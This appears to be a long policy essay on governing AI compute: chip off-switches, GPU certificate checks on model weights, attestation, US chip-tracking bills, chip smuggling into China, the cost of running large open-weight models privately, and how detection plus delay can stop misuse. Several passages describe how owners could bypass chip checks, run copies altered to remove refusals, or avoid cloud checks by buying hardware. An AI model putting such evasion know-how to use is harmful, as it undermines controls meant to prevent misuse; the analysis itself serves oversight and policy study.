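Remote disabling goes further. In a scheme described by RAND, a US research organisation, a chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed if its owner didn't renew a digital licence, so a one-day job would take more than three months. This could make stolen or diverted chips nearly worthless. But the authorities would need evidence from elsewhere that a chip was involved in a crime before they could use the scheme against a criminal, and disabling the chip would also stop any innocent work on it.

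### Checking a model before it loads

Some proposed checks concern the model itself. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, published in August 2026, suggests that GPUs, the graphics chips used for most AI work, should load a model only if it has an approved safety certificate. The proposal is meant for open-weight models.

Such a check could use attestation, a cryptographic proof issued by hardware of what software or model is running on it. Nvidia's H100 already supports attestation, although not for this purpose. A certificate check based on it might work like this:

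1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip during manufacture and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signature, but only the chip can produce it.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the maker's signature on its basic software. This stops the owner from replacing the software with a version that skips later checks.
3. Before loading a model, the trusted software calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the weights. Changing even one weight produces a different hash.
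4. The software looks for a certificate in which an approved authority has signed that hash. If there is no valid certificate, the model doesn't load.
5. If a regulator wants proof, it sends the chip a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hash and the details of its software. The random number prevents the owner from sending an old report again.

The proposal compares this with the certificates that websites use to show they handle visitors' data securely. The comparison fails because the certificate check protects browser users, who have little reason to turn it off. Someone who wants to run a model without refusals has a strong reason to bypass the chip's check, and has physical possession of the chip.

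The author would put the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. New chips generally need recent versions of CUDA, so owners couldn't easily avoid the check by keeping an old version. They could use older chips, but running the largest models on them would be slower and more expensive. Because CUDA's code is secret, the author built a demonstration on hardware from AMD, a competing chip maker.

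The proposal leaves open who would issue the certificates. A company, a national government and an international body would have different interests, and developers in China might not accept an American authority. Nvidia would also have to agree to limit what its customers can do with its products, or a government would have to force it to.

Deciding what counts as safe is harder, because nobody has a reliable way to show that a model is safe. The author suggests certifying only the version of a model that its developer originally published, on the assumption that developers include reasonable safeguards. This would block copies that someone had altered to remove refusals, but it would do much less about originals with weak safeguards. For example, the original GLM-5.2, which didn't refuse CAISI's exploit-building tasks, could still run with a valid certificate.

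Harmless changes to a model would also require new certificates. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes produces new weights with a new hash, as does a hobbyist who compresses a model to fit on a smaller chip. The author would reduce this burden by applying the rule only to dangerously powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level of Anthropic's safety scale. But a chip can't measure how capable an unfamiliar set of weights is. It could measure the model's size, but a size limit would restrict some large harmless models and allow capable small ones.

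Attestation can also make misuse harder to see. Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models, uses attestation to assure customers that it can't read their conversations. A regulator could require hosts to use attestation to prove that an approved filter was running alongside the model. This would preserve some privacy, since the filter could check requests without showing them to the host's staff. But the filter would still make mistakes, as any classifier does, and only hosts that followed the rule would run it.

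The technology has improved quickly. In April 2026, Ansari reported that Nvidia's version didn't yet support jobs spread over several chips. A commenter on the GPU proposal has since used Tinfoil to chat with Kimi K3, which is far too big for one chip. The commenter also cites an expert who thinks Nvidia's version has probably had little testing, so skilled attackers might still find a serious flaw.

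### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready and a stronger one isn't. The table gives the main examples.

| Readiness | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, classifying the jobs of cooperative customers |
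| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks using software, a register of chips, classifying disguised jobs, attestation with existing commercial hardware |
| Needs research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Usage metering on chips, off-switches, attestation secure against a state |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Cluster limits built into chips, training runs that need several parties' approval |

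None of the mechanisms in the first row requires a new chip function. Rahman and Tajdari's results bring the classification of disguised jobs closer to use, at least where a provider controls the machines. Remote disabling falls between two levels because Ansari thinks it needs more technical development and considers its political prospects speculative.

New chip functions would take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that usage metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. In the meantime, people could keep using older chips, and other countries could learn to make advanced chips without the function.

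Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about a separate secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and enforce rules on it. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still listed this approach among those that need research and development.

No chip can withstand every attack by an owner with enough time and equipment, so Ansari argues for hardware that is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. The owner could still break into such a chip, but not without leaving traces for an inspector. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on a similar principle when it checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

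How well a chip must resist tampering depends on who is attacking. For companies and rich criminal groups, Ansari wants cheating to cost more than following the rules. States have specialised laboratories and could defeat the protection on a single chip, so the aim is for inspectors to be able to discover the tampering later. Ansari adds that even a state would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one by one. A flaw secretly introduced during design or manufacture would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

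This reasoning works better for treaties than for misuse. A state that wants to train a frontier model in secret may need thousands of altered chips, while a criminal group could run a large open-weight model on a few dozen. Traces of tampering also matter only if someone examines the chip. A country that signs a treaty may accept inspectors, but a criminal group won't. The police might find the traces after a raid, but by then they would already have identified the group some other way.

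### The chip-security bills and Nvidia

US lawmakers have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Department of Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods that could be used under the draft: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. Only the last would need a technical check of a chip's location.

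The bill is close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, whose committee handles export controls, approved its inclusion on 3 December 2026. On 9 December The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the defence bill included it and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days.

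The same package includes two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that it also covers Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, a provision backed by Senator David McCormick, who sponsored the Senate's Remote Access Security Act. The other measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

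All three measures are meant to keep technology from rival states. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports them, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" so that the government can tell which country it goes to. The Chip Security Act would help the authorities find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't require anyone to check what people do with chips in permitted countries. The tracking requirement doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

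The chip industry has opposed the bill in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

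Nvidia has since begun to introduce its own tracking. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company said on 30 November it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses telemetry and signal delays to judge whether they are where they should be. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

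The announcement weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible, at least at the country level. But Nvidia is setting this requirement for its own customers and can change or drop it. The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement and extend it beyond the cloud companies Nvidia has chosen.

### Power over chips

An off-switch in every advanced chip would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Hospitals, banks and scientists also depend on these chips, so a government could put pressure on another country or on its critics at home by threatening to switch the chips off. Ansari regards politics as the main obstacle to remote disabling, because many governments would refuse to accept the advantage it would give the few countries that dominate chip production, above all the United States.

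The comparison supporters often make between AI chips and nuclear material has limits. Inspectors can follow uranium to a power station without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many uses, most of them legitimate, and the available methods can't pick out the dangerous ones without affecting the rest. A system strict enough to prevent most misuse would therefore have to monitor or restrict many people who had done nothing wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency also works with the consent of member states and can't shut down a reactor remotely.

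One way to reduce the danger is to share control. Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip's licence should need approval from every government in a group, or from a majority of them. If five governments all had to approve each licence, any one of them could shut down the chips by refusing. Under majority rule, three would have to refuse. Shared control has no working prototype. Its designers still have to decide who would belong to the group, how members would protect their keys and what would happen if a member didn't respond.

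Governments could also choose mechanisms that report on chips but can't disable them. A location check shows which country a chip is in, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier doesn't read a customer's code or data. These mechanisms are closer to being ready for use and easier to reconcile with privacy. They still collect information that a repressive government could abuse, for example to find out which of its critics' organisations are training models.

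A third way is to control only large clusters, in line with Sastry and colleagues' advice to leave small-scale computing alone. This would spare most people and still cover frontier training, but it would miss most misuse by people who run their own models, because they need so few chips. Extending the controls to small clusters would give governments power over many more ordinary users.

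## Buying hardware to avoid the checks

Someone who owns enough chips doesn't need a cloud provider, and the chips on sale today have few of the controls that researchers have proposed building into them. Some critics conclude that customer checks are aimed at the wrong people. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Customer checks bind only people who rent chips or use a hosted model.
2. Some actors can buy their own hardware.
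3. The actors who can buy hardware are the most dangerous.
4. The checks therefore miss the people who matter most.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is only partly true.

When a model is open-weight, customer checks restrict only people who rent hardware. But someone who buys a server still can't run a closed model such as Claude without stealing its weights, so they have to settle for an open-weight model that is some months behind. This may be one reason the state-sponsored hackers of 2025 used Anthropic's service despite its monitoring.

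### What it costs to run a large model

To run a model privately, a buyer needs enough memory to hold its weights. The amount is

*memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.*

Developers often use 16 bits per parameter in training. Users can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but may make the model less accurate. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits needs

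*1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes,*

or 500 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, so the weights fit. The remaining 140 gigabytes are available as working memory, which the model needs for the text it is processing.

The largest open-weight models no longer fit on such a server. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 at the top of its index for large open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At 4 bits per parameter, the formula gives 1.4 terabytes. The real files are probably a little larger, since the earlier Kimi K3 has the same number of parameters and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips. Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each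 token, but Spheron notes that all of them must be in memory because the next token may need any of them.

Holding 1.56 terabytes takes 20 H100s. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a buyer would need three servers, or 24 chips. Sellers rarely publish prices for such machines, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, lists the size and value of several large deals. They imply a price of about $25,000 per H100 before any smuggler's markup. Three servers would then cost

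*24 × $25,000 = $600,000.*

Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed to run a model. AMD says that Kimi K3 fits on one server with eight of its MI355X chips. Based on Epoch's figures, chips in a shipment of mostly Nvidia B200s cost about $34,000 each. A buyer would need 16 B200s to run Kimi K3, which would cost about $540,000 at that price. These sums leave out networking, cooling and electricity, and someone who buys three servers would probably pay more per chip than a company that buys thousands.

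Renting is far cheaper than buying for a short job. At $5.60 per chip-hour, the 2024 price that Sastry and colleagues used, 24 H100s cost about $134 an hour, or $6,500 for a weekend. A customer could rent them continuously for about six months for $600,000. Even people who can afford to buy have a financial reason to rent, unless they expect to use the chips for a long time.

### Five tasks and four kinds of actor

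Running a small model takes much less hardware. Google's Gemma 4 26B needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at 4-bit precision, according to the cloud company GMI Cloud, so it fits on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card in a home computer. Customer checks at cloud providers won't affect someone for whom a model of this size is enough.

The cost of fine-tuning depends on how much of the model changes. Light fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, so it needs little more hardware than running the model. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The software then has to store each weight along with information about how to change it, which typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter:

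*2.8 trillion × 16 bytes = 44.8 terabytes.*

That would take up 560 H100s, which would cost $14 million to buy. This is still fewer than the 758 H100s that the US rule of November 2026 lets a data centre provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

Training a frontier model from scratch is much more expensive. Buying the 20,000 H100s that could train GPT-4, a model from 2023, in 39 days would cost $500 million. The table compares the cost of these tasks with what each kind of actor could plausibly afford. The entries for actors are rough judgements based on cost alone.

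| Task | Chips | Cost of chips | Lone individual | Organised group | Large company | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a small model | 1 consumer card | Price of a home computer | Buys | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| Run Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 H100s | $600,000 | Rents | Rents, or buys if rich | Buys | Buys |
| Fine-tune it lightly | 24 H100s or slightly more | $600,000 or slightly more | Rents | Rents, or buys if rich | Buys | Buys |
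| Fine-tune all of it | 560 H100s | $14 million | Out of reach | Rents for a few days | Buys | Buys |
| Train a model like GPT-4 | 20,000 H100s | $500 million | Out of reach | Out of reach | Only the largest buy | Rich states buy |

### The people in between

The table suggests that checks on cloud customers mainly constrain those who need more than a desktop computer but can't afford a server. These include individuals with some savings and most criminal gangs and extremist groups, if they want to run or alter one of the largest open-weight models.

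Two trends are changing who is in this group. As small models improve, more people can do what they want on a home computer and no longer need to rent. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models on consumer chips matched the frontier within a year or less, which implies that a patient person could often just wait for a capable enough model to run at home. But the largest open-weight models have grown. A trillion-parameter model fits on one server of H100s, while Kimi K3.1 Pro needs three, so someone who insists on the best available model is now less likely to be able to buy the hardware.

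Some members of the middle group can avoid cloud providers without buying hardware, because they can pay a company that already hosts the model. Many actors who could buy hardware will rent anyway because it is quicker and cheaper. The claim about a middle group is therefore right about who has no alternative to renting, but it understates how many people a check would cover in practice. Nobody has published a count of either group.

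### Whether the richest actors are the most dangerous

A state can do more damage than a gang, and it can buy almost any hardware that export controls allow. But states already have hackers, laboratories and spies, so a model may add relatively little to what they can do. A small group trying to make a biological weapon without a biologist might gain much more from the same model. The risk of losing territory or trade if another country traces an attack to them also deters some states. A person who wants to kill as many people as possible may have little money for hardware and no fear of punishment.

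Some groups that intend to cause mass harm also have money. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, employed trained chemists and had built its own chemical plant. A group like that could probably afford three servers. Such groups are rare, but one could do so much harm that rarity alone isn't a reason to ignore them.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) lend the critics some support in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, arguing that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the misuse risk from them "is concentrated among well-resourced actors". If so, customer checks would do little to prevent misuse of the largest models, because the people capable of it wouldn't need to rent computing power. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai,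 which publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the conclusion that few people can misuse them.

But the framework's argument works only if chips are hard to rent. Someone who can spend $6,500 on a weekend's rental doesn't have to be well resourced, at least financially. A cloud provider that turned away customers it couldn't identify would keep more of these people out, which would make the framework's claim more accurate. The claim is therefore a better argument for customer checks than against them.

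Expertise may also be less of a barrier than the framework implies, because running a model whose safeguards someone else has removed takes much less skill than removing them.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

The best evidence that actors can get around hardware controls comes from China, where US rules have restricted sales of advanced chips since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The equivalent of 660,000 would be about a third of the computing power in China, and enough for 33 clusters that could each train GPT-4 in 39 days.

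Epoch combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s were diverted. Epoch lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, and its median was 700,000.

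The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch assumed it was between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total therefore depends heavily on a figure nobody has measured for chips.

Two cases account for roughly 90% of the alleged diversion. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers to a company that sent many of them on to China. Epoch notes that the indictment explicitly claims only $510 million worth of servers reached the country. A Supermicro co-founder has pleaded not guilty (Gerut 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

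The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved in court where the other 50,000 or so went.

Trade figures also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is not proof, because countries' trade records also disagree for innocent reasons.

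Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China in this way. The admission is more credible because Nvidia had commercial reasons to play down the problem, but Huang did not estimate its size.

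In testimony quoted in PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), Huang blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells chips to other companies, which assemble them into computers. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China.

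Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take them home. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, referring to reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

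Renting chips this way may matter more than smuggling them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. Most of it comes from domestic companies and foreign cloud services. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips would be about a quarter of that total.

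Much of the foreign rental was legal until November 2026, so it often got around the purpose of the export controls without violating them. The November rule limits service to Chinese companies and requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Secretary judged that chips sent to these countries were more likely than usual to end up elsewhere.

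There is strong evidence that some actors, at least large companies in a rival state, can get hardware despite controls. But many rich companies rented hardware instead of buying it, so they depended on data centres that a government could require to check customers.

It is much weaker evidence about terrorists and criminals. The known buyers mostly want chips for business or research. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. In one of Epoch's cases, the customer made electrical appliances. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal within China, so these buyers had a fairly open market. None of the customers identified in Epoch's list of cases is a terrorist group or criminal gang.

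Export controls don't stop a gang in Ohio from buying a server at home, so it doesn't need smugglers. The smuggling figures therefore can't show whether such gangs want their own hardware or how often they buy it. A successful ransomware group could afford the hardware, but it could also use something cheaper, such as a hosted model or a stolen account.

Chinese sellers of restricted chips deal in small quantities as well as large ones, which matters for small groups. The Wall Street Journal found in 2024 that many sellers had dozens of chips each month, and CNAS (2025) counted 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. An order large enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro would not stand out. One country's controls are unlikely to keep such quantities from every dangerous group. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) argues that the United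 States would have to coordinate with other countries to stop terrorists and criminals from getting computing power elsewhere.

### How falling costs change who can buy

The cost of a given AI capability falls over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to better chips, which provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms, which need fewer operations to reach the same performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

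Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which an actor with a fixed budget can reach a higher level than before. Both happen at once, so a small developer may match last year's best model while the largest developers are already training a better one.

The GPT-3 example shows how quickly access could spread. If costs keep falling tenfold every two years, the time until an actor with a smaller budget can train the same model is

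*years = 2 × log₁₀(original cost ÷ budget).*

For a model that first cost $100 million, someone with $1 million would have to wait four years:

*2 × log₁₀(100,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 2 × 2 = 4.*

With $10,000, the wait would be eight years. The rate comes from one example and could change, but it shows that having a hundredth of the budget delays access but doesn't prevent it.

This calculation assumes, as Pilz and colleagues' basic model does, that actors can use only the models they train themselves. But actors can also download open-weight models, which they pay only to run, not to train. The delay then depends on how long open-weight developers take to catch up with closed ones, which is months.

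The hardware for running models is also getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the operations available per dollar from chips used in machine learning doubled about every two years. If the price of enough chips for Kimi K3.1 Pro fell at the same rate, $600,000 would become $75,000 after six years. The price may fall more slowly, because running a large model depends heavily on memory, which may not get cheaper as quickly. But better algorithms could also fit the same capability into a smaller model. Over time, more people will be able to avoid cloud checks on any particular capability by buying their own hardware.

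Whether the performance effect makes up for this depends on the kind of misuse. The leading developers can use their better models to find software flaws before weaker models exploit them, and to detect attacks. Even if their models stop improving, they have enough chips to run many more copies than an attacker can. Pilz and colleagues accept that this won't always be enough. A very good protein model, for example, may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one, in which case the leaders' advantage does little for the victims.

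### What a buyer can't easily avoid

Buying hardware creates records that renting doesn't. C4ADS found the universities' purchases in Chinese government records, and used trade data to trace 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres could hold, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's staff carried out an inspection over one $120 million order in Epoch's list because it was so large. But in these cases, investigators often read the records only after the chips had moved. For an ordinary domestic sale of three servers, the seller may have an invoice that nobody else ever looks at.

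Renters can often start within minutes, while buyers have to order the machines, wait for delivery, install them and get the model running. This delay is useful only if the authorities or other defenders use the time to act.

Electricity is a serious obstacle for training but a small one for running a model. An H100 in the Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues described draws about 1.25 kilowatts, excluding cooling. Twenty-four of them would draw

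*24 × 1.25 = 30 kilowatts,*

which is roughly the average use of 25 American homes. Many small commercial buildings could supply that. The 25 megawatts for 20,000 chips would require a large grid connection, and the electricity company would know about it.

Running a finished model also takes less skill than training one. Training a frontier model is a difficult engineering project, and Pilz and colleagues stress that a large supply of chips doesn't guarantee a powerful model. To run a finished one, Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3.1 Pro includes commands for starting it with standard software, and some companies sell help with the installation. The owner still has to keep several expensive machines working together, which probably requires at least one experienced engineer, and an engineer recruited by a criminal group is another person who could inform on it.

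Limited scale may be the most lasting disadvantage of owning hardware. A renter who needs ten times as many chips for a day can order them, while an owner is limited to the machines they have. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving Kimi K3 to many users, according to Northflank, a company that helps customers run models. At $25,000 each, those would cost $1.6 million.

This matters for a gang that wants to run conversations with thousands of fraud victims at once, or to attack hundreds of companies in the same week. It matters much less for a group that wants help with a biological weapon, because that group might need only a few correct answers, and one slow copy of the model could provide them.

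## When delay prevents harm

A criminal group that has to order servers, recruit an engineer or spend a working day on a jailbreak starts its attack later than it wanted to. This delay can reduce harm in three ways. Some people give up, authorities may notice the preparations and step in, and possible victims may strengthen their defences before the attack. A check may work in only one of these ways.

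### People who give up

Friction can make people give up even if nobody is watching them. It works best on those who act on impulse or have little skill. Suppose someone has to get past three obstacles, and each makes 30% of the people who reach it give up. The share who get past all three is

*0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34,*

or about a third. The real share would probably be higher, because the people who get past the first obstacle tend to be the more determined ones.

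Aum Shinrikyo tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993. The cult had money and motivation but lacked expertise, according to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*. Its members used the wrong strain of the bacterium, and their liquid contained too few spores. The difficulty of the biology may have saved many lives, but the cult kept trying to kill people. The failure gave the Japanese authorities two years to stop the cult before its nerve gas attack, but they failed to do so.

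### Delay counts only after an alarm

Delay helps protect a nuclear site only if, after an alarm, the intruder's remaining work will take longer than the guards need to respond. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, teaches this rule to people who design fences, sensors and guard forces. In Sandia's course text, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), guards interrupt an intruder if they arrive in sufficient numbers before the intruder finishes. The critical detection point is the last sensor on the intruder's route that gives them enough time to do so. Training slides from the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) list the same principle as "delay after detection".

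For a single alarm, the chance of stopping the intruder is

*chance of detection × chance that the response takes less time than the delay remaining.*

To apply the rule to AI misuse, suppose a gang rents chips to prepare an attack on a hospital. The cloud provider's checks have a 40% chance of raising an alarm while the gang still has 20 days of work left. Investigators need between 10 and 50 days to identify the gang and cut off its access, with every duration in that range equally likely. The chance that they finish within 20 days is (20 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10), or 25%. The table shows how adding delay or improving detection changes the chance of stopping the attack.

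| Change | Chance of an alarm | Days left after it | Chance of responding in time | Chance of stopping the gang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20 | 25% | 10% |
| Twice as much delay after the alarm | 40% | 40 | 75% | 30% |
| 20 more days of delay before the alarm | 40% | 20 | 25% | 10% |
| Twice the chance of an alarm | 80% | 20 | 25% | 20% |
| No alarm, original delay | 0% | – | – | 0% |
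| No alarm, twice the delay | 0% | – | – | 0% |

In this example, adding 20 days after the alarm doubles the delay and triples the investigators' chance of stopping the gang, because slow investigations then have time to finish. Adding those 20 days before the alarm gains nothing, and neither does doubling the delay if nobody is alerted. Even if the gang needed a year to finish, investigators would stop it only 40% of the time, because they would never hear of the other cases.

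Someone also has to pass the alarm on. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook on physical protection covers this in an appendix, *EASI Model*, which multiplies the chance of detection by the chance that the message reaches the response force. Matter's text adds the chance that the guards then defeat the intruder. Suppose the cloud provider reports only half of its alarms, and investigators who respond in time succeed in 80% of cases. With 40 days left after the alarm, the chance of stopping the gang becomes

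*0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 12%,*

instead of 30%.

Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign in September 2025, after the critical detection point for the few organisations that the attackers had already broken into. The attackers still had work to do on the other targets, so banning their accounts could prevent harm there.

Matter rates a whole site by the intruder's easiest route. By this standard, cloud checks would be nearly worthless against anyone who can run a good enough model at home. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* similarly argues that the chance to detect misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has been lost now that strong models run on local hardware.

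That goes too far. People don't always take the route that is hardest to monitor, as the spies who used Claude show. A model is also only part of what an attacker needs. A group that wants to release a pathogen also has to obtain biological material, buy equipment and find somewhere to work. Any of these steps could expose the group, even if nobody sees its conversations with the model.

The nuclear comparison also understates how hard it is to respond to AI misuse. Guards at a nuclear site know what they are protecting and can arrive within minutes, but investigators of AI misuse may have to find out who the suspect is, where they live and whether they have broken a law. An attacker who loses one account can also open another, while an intruder caught at a nuclear site rarely gets a second try.

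### Reedley and Las Vegas

Two illegal laboratories in the United States show how authorities can be warned of a danger and fail to use the time that follows. AI played no known part in either. In December 2022 a building inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside she found freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 laboratory mice, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*.

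She told the FBI, which closed its inquiry about two months later because it believed the building held no weapons of mass destruction. In May 2023 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the labels to list at least 20 potentially infectious agents, but it refused to test any samples, even after local officials offered to pay. The officials then destroyed the samples under a court order. In October federal agents arrested the man behind the laboratory, Jia Bei Zhu, on charges concerning medical test kits.

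On 31 January 2026, police raided a house in Las Vegas after a tip and found refrigerators containing vials of unknown liquids. AP reported that officials had linked the house to Zhu, who had been in custody since 2023. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* says that authorities had known about possible Las Vegas connections since 2023.

Public documents support only a weaker claim. Fresno County Public Health's *Return of Fresno County Department of Public Health's Abatement Warrant* (July 2023) named one of the companies responsible for the Reedley site as a Nevada corporation. The House committee's report (November 2023) includes a receipt for setting up a "Nevada holding company". Neither document points to the house. According to *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a briefing by southern Nevada's counter-terrorism centre (SNCTC), the materials did not reach the house until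 late 2023, when they came from another Las Vegas address. The centre first heard about the matter from the FBI in January 2026.

So a clue pointing to Nevada was on the public record for about two and a half years before the raid. The Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026) quotes Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, as saying that anyone could have connected the two sites with a Google records search. No public document shows that an investigator did so in 2023. More delay would not have helped, because the authorities already had years and no one was responsible for following up the clue.

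The wait also damaged evidence. According to *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026), the FBI said in March 2026 that many of the Las Vegas materials had degraded, which limited its ability to identify them. The Nevada briefing says investigators had recovered 1,266 samples and tested 15, and it lists two types of flu virus under the results.

Nobody has shown that anyone was preparing an attack at either site. Howell writes that Zhu was "apparently" able to keep the Las Vegas laboratory running from custody, but the Nevada briefing describes only an attempt to open one. Zhu's lawyer denies that Zhu was involved in any laboratory there. The House committee found that, apart from a freezer reportedly marked "Ebola", the labelled pathogens were inconsistent with a biological weapons programme. In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of conspiracy, selling more than a million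 false COVID-19 tests and lying to regulators. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) notes that none of the convictions concerned the pathogens. In late October KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported that sentencing had been postponed again.

In this case, an earlier alarm could have come from the pathogen sellers. Zhu's companies bought pathogens from accredited American laboratories, and the House committee found no sign that the laboratories had vetted the companies. A bill introduced in response would make distributors of highly pathogenic agents record each buyer's identity and intended use, and keep the records for at least three years. The bill had not passed by 2 February 2026, when one of its sponsors described it to the House (*Illegal Bio Lab in Las Vegas*, Congressional Record,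 2026). Such records could help investigators find a dangerous group even if it ran its AI model at home.

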